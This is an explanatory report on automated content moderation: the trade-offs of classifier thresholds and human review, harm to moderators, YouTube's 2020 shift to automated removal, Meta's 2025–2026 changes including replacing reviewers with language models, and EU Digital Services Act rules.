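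Developers can also train moderation software on moderators' past decisions. *Crossmod* (2019) describes a system for Reddit designed after interviews with 11 moderators from 10 communities. The system combines classifiers trained on past removals in many communities, so a new community can use it before building up its own record. In a test simulating live conversations from two large communities, Crossmod was 86 percent accurate at predicting what moderators would remove, with recall above 87.5 percent. The four moderators who judged its output would have removed 95.3 percent of the comments it flagged, but four people are too few to show that moderators in general would agree.

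### How much work is left for people?

Even when a large platform chooses cases well, people still have a lot to read. Tonneau and colleagues used HateDay, the sample of one day's tweets, to estimate how much hate speech reviewers would catch by reading the tweets that the best public classifier scored highest. To catch more than 80 percent, reviewers would have to read at least 10 percent of all tweets. Reading 10 percent would catch between 70 and 90 percent of the hate speech in most languages and countries, but only 40 percent in Turkish. Reading 1 percent would catch 20 to 40 percent in most languages and countries.

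Ten percent of a day's tweets was 19,300 in Kenya and 5.1 million in English. At 30 seconds a tweet, it would take about 20 people to review the Kenyan tweets in eight hours, and about 5,300 to review the English ones.

About 0.4 percent of English tweets were hateful, so if reviewers read a tenth of the tweets and found 80 percent of the hate, only about 3 percent of what they read would be hateful. By the rule above, reading such tweets is worthwhile only if avoiding one miss is worth more than about 30 reviews. That may be true of calls for violence, but it is hardly true of ordinary insults. In the earlier example, avoiding a miss was worth only about three reviews, so a site that weighed them that way would leave nearly all these tweets up.

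Tonneau and colleagues point out that platforms try to reduce how often people see hate speech, which matters more than how many hateful posts exist. A platform can therefore review fast-spreading posts sooner, because a missed hateful post does more harm as more people see it.

The number of available reviewers also changes from hour to hour. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, note that Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in spring 2023, or 4 million posts per reviewer. If the limits for sending posts to review are fixed, the queue overflows when posts surge, and reviewers miss chances to correct mistakes when few posts arrive. Lykouris and Weng propose sending a post to review only if the expected harm of trusting the software outweighs the delay the post would cause. They estimate that delay from the number of similar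 posts already waiting.

This amounts to raising R in the simpler rule as the queue grows. If R rose from 0.3 to 0.5, the site would review only content scoring between 0.5 and 0.875. In simulations, the method did substantially better than rules that ignored the queue. A forum could get some of the benefit by narrowing the range of scores that triggers review whenever its moderators fall behind.

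Lykouris and Weng also warn that if reviewers see only the posts the software selects, the software gets no new labels for the rest and can keep making the same mistake indefinitely. Their method therefore reserves some reviews for posts whose labels would most improve the classifier, even if reviewing them has little immediate benefit.

### Harm to reviewers

Reading abuse for a living can damage people's mental health. *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, an online survey of moderators, found more psychological distress among those who saw distressing content more often. Because the survey was cross-sectional, it can't prove that the content caused the distress. In *I've Seen Enough*, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) studied 166 moderators in several countries and suggested that workload, team structure and support may also affect mental health.

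Much of this research covers people who also review images and video, so it may overstate the harm from reading comments. Moderators at TaskUs, an outsourcing company, described bullying and attacks on religion, race or sexuality as less immediately distressing than torture or child abuse. But TaskUs sells moderation services, and content that is less distressing at first could still do harm that builds up over months.

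Besides saving money, automatic blocking spares reviewers some of the worst comments. But if the classifier also removes harmless comments from the queue, reviewers see a higher proportion of abuse than they would in an ordinary discussion. They may work fewer hours but find each hour harder, so a site that automates should track how much abuse each person reads as well as how long they work.

The rule also leaves out this harm if R includes only wages. Hartmann and colleagues cite reports of outsourced moderators earning as little as $1.80 an hour. At 30 seconds a comment, a reviewer on $15 an hour costs 12.5 cents per comment and one on $1.80 costs 1.5 cents. If R is 0.3 at the higher wage, it falls to 0.036 at the lower one, and the range worth reviewing widens to scores between 0.04 and 0.99. Under the rule, lower wages therefore mean that people review more abuse, unless the site also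 counts the harm to them in R.

Software is much cheaper still. Microsoft's service cost $0.40 per 1,000 comments when Hartmann and colleagues audited it, so running a classifier on every comment adds almost nothing to the cost of a system with human reviewers. Setting up the classifier well is harder, and Hartmann and colleagues recommend that providers give customers better guidance on choosing thresholds.

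### Warnings, delays and second thoughts

A site can also do something milder than blocking, which makes mistakes cheaper. Suppose an action costs an acceptable writer A and prevents a share s of the harm from an abusive comment. It is better than doing nothing when

p > A/(A + sM)

For example, asking writers whether they really want to post might impose a burden of 0.05 on the writer of an acceptable post and prevent a fifth of the harm. With M = 1, the site should ask at scores of 0.2 or higher, even though a review isn't worthwhile below 0.3. The prompt needs no moderator and doesn't hold posts for review. Discourse's suggested thresholds for its Perspective plugin, given earlier, follow the same logic.

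Tonneau and colleagues cite Katsaros and colleagues (2022) as evidence that such prompts can reduce hate speech. The prompts probably work best on people who post in anger and would regret it. Someone determined to insult others can ignore the prompt or use it to find wording that the classifier misses. Frequent prompts can also annoy people whose dialect or identity words raise their scores, so even a mild action isn't harmless if it keeps affecting the same group.

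Holding a comment until a moderator has read it protects readers but delays acceptable comments. Suppose the delay is a tenth as bad as a wrongful block, so its harm is 0.4, and half the harm from an abusive comment would occur before a moderator reached it. By the same formula, the site should hold comments that score above 0.4/(0.4 + 0.5), or 0.44. It can publish those between 0.3 and 0.44 at once and review them afterwards. The delays also make review less worthwhile, which narrows the range of scores to review somewhat. A newspaper can hold comments overnight without much damage to the discussion, but a message in a live chat is useless after a few minutes.

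When a site removes something, it can explain why. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, a study of 32 million Reddit posts by Shagun Jhaver and colleagues, compared removal explanations with what users did afterwards, including whether moderators removed their later posts. According to a 2019 forum post with the same title that quotes the study, the results suggest that educating users can improve a community more than punishing them. Moderators who explain removals may also run better communities in other ways, so the explanations may not be the only cause of the improvement. But explanations take little effort to provide, and a writer who knows which rule a comment broke can fix the comment or make a better appeal.

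## What happened when platforms relied more on automation?

When YouTube relied more on software in 2020, it removed nearly twice as many videos as in the previous quarter, and the success rate of appeals doubled. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, cut back its automatic removals in 2025 and reported far fewer mistakes. It has since been handing human reviewers' work to large language models. Meta reports that the models do better than people, but some employees describe wrongful removals and teams too small to correct them.

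### YouTube during the pandemic

YouTube's software normally flags videos and sends them to people for a decision. Each quarter, reviewers find that millions of flagged videos don't break the rules, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). When YouTube sent many reviewers home in March 2020, it let the software remove videos that nobody had checked, rather than limit enforcement to what the remaining staff could check. YouTube knew that the software would remove some acceptable videos.

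The table's removal figures come from Tubefilter (2020), and its appeal figures come from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* and The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI*.

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
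| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Reinstated, as a share of appeals | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstated, as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

The jump looks smaller against the same quarter of 2019. YouTube removed about 9 million videos in that quarter, according to the Hungarian government's *YouTube set a record in the second quarter of 2020*, so removals rose by about 25% year on year.

The last two rows suggest very different error rates for YouTube. The 1.4 percent is close to a minimum, since many people never appeal. If the other removals were wrong as often as the appealed ones, YouTube wrongly removed over 5 million videos in three months. That estimate is almost certainly too high, since people mostly appeal when they think they have a case. About two thirds of the removed videos had ten views or fewer, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using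 more automation* (2020), and few people would appeal the removal of a spam video that almost nobody watched.

YouTube deliberately accepted more mistaken removals in the areas where it thought missing a violation would do the most harm. Removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000. To limit the effect of mistakes, YouTube added staff to handle appeals. It also stopped giving strikes, the penalties that count against a channel, for most videos it removed without human review.

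Only 0.9 percent of the removed videos were taken down for harassment and 0.7 percent for hateful content, according to MyJoyOnline. YouTube also removed about 2 billion comments that quarter, three times as many as the quarter before according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*. The appeal figures cover only videos.

By September, YouTube was bringing reviewers back. Its chief product officer, Neal Mohan, told the Financial Times that machines couldn't be as precise as people, and that people make more nuanced decisions in areas such as hate speech and harassment.

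### Meta removes less in 2025

In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company's filters would focus on illegal content and severe violations. For lesser violations, Meta would wait for someone to report the post. The filters would also "require much higher confidence before taking down content", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*. This higher threshold should mean fewer wrongful removals and more missed abuse.

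Wrongful removals did fall at Meta, which was removing millions of posts a day in December 2024 and estimated that one or two in every ten of those removals were mistakes. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company turned off some of the systems that made the most mistakes, raised thresholds on others, and in some cases required several layers of review. By the end of March, it had halved the number of mistakes in the United States. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75 percent.

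The digital-rights group SMEX argues that the improvement came partly from looking for fewer violations. A platform that removes 1,000 posts a day, 150 of them wrongly, would make only 75 mistakes if it removed 500 posts at the same error rate. It would have halved its mistakes without getting better at telling abuse from acceptable speech. Meta did remove much less. Facebook acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content in the first quarter of 2025, its lowest figure since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*.

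Later figures suggest that Meta's decisions also became somewhat more accurate. The estimate from December 2024 implies an accuracy of 80 to 90 percent, although it left out large spam attacks and may not be strictly comparable with the later figures. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put the share of correct removals at more than 90 percent on Facebook and more than 87 percent on Instagram. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put the shares at about 91 and 92 percent by mid-2026.

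It is harder to tell how much more abuse Meta missed. Meta estimates prevalence, the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. For bullying and harassment on Facebook, this estimate rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.07–0.08 percent in early 2025, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. The estimate rose again in the third quarter, but Meta attributed most of that increase to a change in how it trained the reviewers who label the samples.

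The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found a much larger change, with hateful comments on Facebook quadrupling since 2025, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment*. Meta disputes that its 2025 policy changes fuelled a rise in antisemitic content, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*.

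These findings don't necessarily conflict. Meta relaxed its hate speech rules when it narrowed its filters, and prevalence counts only what breaks the current rules. A comment that Meta would have counted in 2024 may now be allowed, so prevalence could stay flat while readers see more hostility. Because Meta made both changes at once, it is impossible to say how much of any increase in hostility came from narrowing the filters.

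### Meta replaces reviewers with language models

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on the outside companies that supply many of its reviewers. Meta said it would switch to a system only once that system consistently did better than existing methods. People would still make the riskiest decisions, such as those about appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

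In Meta's early results, one system caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60 percent fewer mistakes. Another stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught before. The other examples involved impersonation, a hijacked account and a fake shop. Meta gave no comparable result for insults or hate speech, where the right answer often depends on context, so these results don't show how well the systems handle abusive comments.

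By June, language models had taken over about half of the review requests that people used to handle, and Meta aimed to pass 90 percent for some types of content by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes the target as a share of staff. The two measures differ because the requests left for people may take the longest.

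Meta also laid off 10 percent of its own workforce in May, according to a Reuters investigation quoted in Slashdot's *How Meta's Plan To Replace Workers With AI Agents Fell Apart*. The 8,000 people who lost their jobs included some on integrity teams, which work on safety, according to APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*. The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%* recounts Reuters' finding that Meta had considered shrinking many teams by up to 60 percent, but dropped the most aggressive part of the plan when the technology fell short. That plan covered the whole company, so its failure is only weak evidence about moderation in particular.

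Constantin reported in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (July 2026) that users who lost their accounts by mistake could often appeal only through more AI. This seems to conflict with Meta's promise in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that humans would make the final decision on such appeals. Both could be true if software handles the first stage and many users never get past it.

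*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) summarises a similar account that employees gave the Guardian in November. They described "skeleton teams", some with half their former staff. One person tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed. The employees also said that the AI systems remove acceptable posts because they miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and that users now find it harder to get mistakes corrected. These are the impressions of a few insiders, who may mostly see cases that went wrong but are also well placed to notice failures that an average would hide.

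### Does Meta's AI make fewer mistakes than people?

Meta told the Guardian that in its latest tests the new systems made, on average, 13 percent fewer mistakes than people and found 10 percent more violations. It hasn't published enough about the tests for outsiders to check these figures.

Suppose human reviewers remove 100 posts, 90 correctly and 10 wrongly. If the AI finds 10 percent more violations and makes 13 percent fewer wrongful removals, it removes 99 posts correctly and 8.7 wrongly. About 92 percent of its removals would then be correct, a modest improvement over the human reviewers' 90 percent.

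"Fewer mistakes" could also mean a lower error rate. If the share of removals that are wrong falls by 13 percent, from 10 to 8.7 percent, the AI makes about 9.4 wrongful removals for every 10 that people make, a drop of only 6 percent. If Meta also uses the AI to review twice as many posts because it is cheap, wrongful removals rise under either interpretation.

The average could also hide an increase in mistakes in some languages. For example, if mistakes fell by 20 percent in the languages where people made nine tenths of their mistakes, and rose by 50 percent in the rest, the overall reduction would still be 13 percent. Meta's figures and the employees' complaints about other languages could therefore both be accurate.

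It is also unclear which model Meta tested. Meta gave the Financial Times the same two percentages in June, when it was telling staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark.

Meta also has not fully explained how it decides which decisions were correct. It compares the AI's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. But it trained the models on reviewers' past decisions, so the comparison could miss mistakes that the AI and the reviewers both make.

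To check the claim, outsiders would need a random sample of posts, including some that neither people nor software removed. Independent raters who speak the language would have to label the posts without knowing whether a person or software had made each decision. Meta would have to publish the counts for each language and rule, with the model version and dates.

If people are wrong in 10 percent of removals and the AI in 8.7 percent, such a check would need roughly 8,000 removals by each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. It would need fewer if people and the AI judged the same posts. Testing one language or one rule separately would take about as many posts again, which Meta could easily afford but a researcher would find expensive.

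### What automatic removal does to users

Error rates don't measure what people do after a platform removes something. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2023) studied this in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, using 412 million Facebook comments. Facebook is more likely to delete comments that score just above a removal threshold than those just below it, though the two groups are otherwise much alike. If the discussions then develop differently, the deletion is probably the cause.

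In threads of up to 20 comments, deleting a comment reduced later rule-breaking, even by other participants, so it may have stopped some arguments from escalating. People whose comments were deleted also broke fewer rules afterwards. They commented less too, but this drop ended sooner, which suggests that deletion discouraged them from breaking the rules more than from taking part. Hiding a comment had little effect.

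An important weakness of this evidence is that the researchers measured rule-breaking by how many later comments Facebook hid or deleted. A writer who learned to phrase the same insult so that the software missed it would appear to have reformed. The method also measures only the effect of deleting borderline comments, and deleting an obvious threat could have a different effect.

In the field experiment mentioned earlier, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues studied readers instead. They used a browser extension to hide toxic content from randomly chosen users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. These users spent less time on social media and saw fewer advertisements. Their own posts also became less toxic, apparently because they saw less abuse.

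The result gives platforms a commercial reason to leave some toxic posts up, since they earn money from the advertisements people see. But the participants had all agreed to install the extension, and everyone else still saw the posts it hid. If a platform removed toxic posts for everyone, people who now stay away because of abuse might come back, and a six-week experiment on existing users couldn't detect their return.

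### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act sets rules for how platforms publish error rates and handle appeals. Article 15 requires companies that use automated moderation to publish indicators of its accuracy and possible rate of error, along with any safeguards. The largest platforms must break the accuracy figures down by official EU language. Small companies are exempt, so a small independent forum in Europe normally doesn't have to publish this information.

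When a platform removes a comment, it must tell the writer why and whether it used automated means to decide. The writer then has at least six months to complain free of charge. Under Article 20, the platform can't decide the complaint solely by automated means, and qualified staff must supervise the decision. A writer who loses can take the case to a certified outside body.

A platform may remove a comment automatically, but a person must be involved if the writer complains. The law doesn't specify how much that person must do, and it is debatable whether someone who approves an LLM's recommendations without reading the comments is supervising it. An appeal process run entirely by AI, like the one many of Meta's users described, would clearly break the rule if Meta used it for complaints in the EU.

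So far, the disclosures have been less informative than the law would lead one to expect. Many platforms left out the figures for individual languages in their first reports on the common template. Because the law doesn't define accuracy, a platform with YouTube's 2020 record could report an error rate of either 1.4 or 50 percent.

Complete figures by language would be the most useful part of these reports, because readers could use them to check the employees' claim that Meta's AI does worse outside English. The 91 and 92 percent that Meta highlights are global averages, so they don't show differences between languages.

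### The policy dispute in 2026

At the start of the pandemic, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, argued that platforms' new automated moderation should be temporary, transparent and easy to appeal. It has since dropped the demand that the automation be temporary. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, York and McSherry (2026) accept that platforms will keep using it, and in the second part of the series they argue that accountability must keep pace.

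EFF wanted fewer wrongful removals but did not support all of Meta's changes in 2025. Meta had promised to stop using automated systems to flag every piece of content and to add staff for appeals. But EFF strongly condemned rule changes that would enable hate toward vulnerable groups, and objected that Meta was selectively allowing more anti-LGBTQ speech. It believed real reforms could protect both free expression and marginalised users.

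Other groups worry more about what platforms leave up. In March 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *More Transparency and Less Spin* warned that Meta's changes could halt enforcement in 97 percent of key areas, including hate speech and bullying. This was a forecast based on what the new policy permitted, and Meta continued to remove some hateful posts without waiting for reports. APC argues that cuts to integrity teams can endanger public safety in the global South, where online abuse has previously led to persecution offline.

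CyberWell, a nonprofit that campaigns against online antisemitism, wants stronger enforcement and sees LLMs as a way to get it. Its founder, Tal-Or Cohen Montemayor, told The Jerusalem Post (*CyberWell publishes guidelines to ensure AI safety standards, combat hate*) that AI could help platforms move "beyond slur lists toward context-based decisions". Under a news post about murdered Israeli embassy workers, for example, commenters praised Hitler as "the half moustache guy". No slur list would catch that, and a model given the comment without the post could easily miss it too. CyberWell's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) also describes inconsistent enforcement against accounts with large followings. If a platform treats those accounts more leniently, interpreting comments more accurately won't fix the problem.

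EFF and CyberWell have different aims, but both want more scrutiny of automated decisions than Meta now allows. They would probably disagree about thresholds, because a lower threshold would catch more coded antisemitism but remove more harmless posts.

CyberWell sent its comments to the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions. The Board asked for public input in 2026 on how companies should use LLMs in moderation, and comments were still arriving in October. The submissions are advice to the Board and don't show what it will recommend. In a separate case, the Board is reviewing for the first time how Meta disables accounts, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). That case is directly relevant to the complaints about wrongful bans.

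Meta doesn't have to follow the Board's policy recommendations. By the end of 2025, it had responded to 326 of them, and for 80 percent it had committed either to carry out the recommendation or to explore whether it could.
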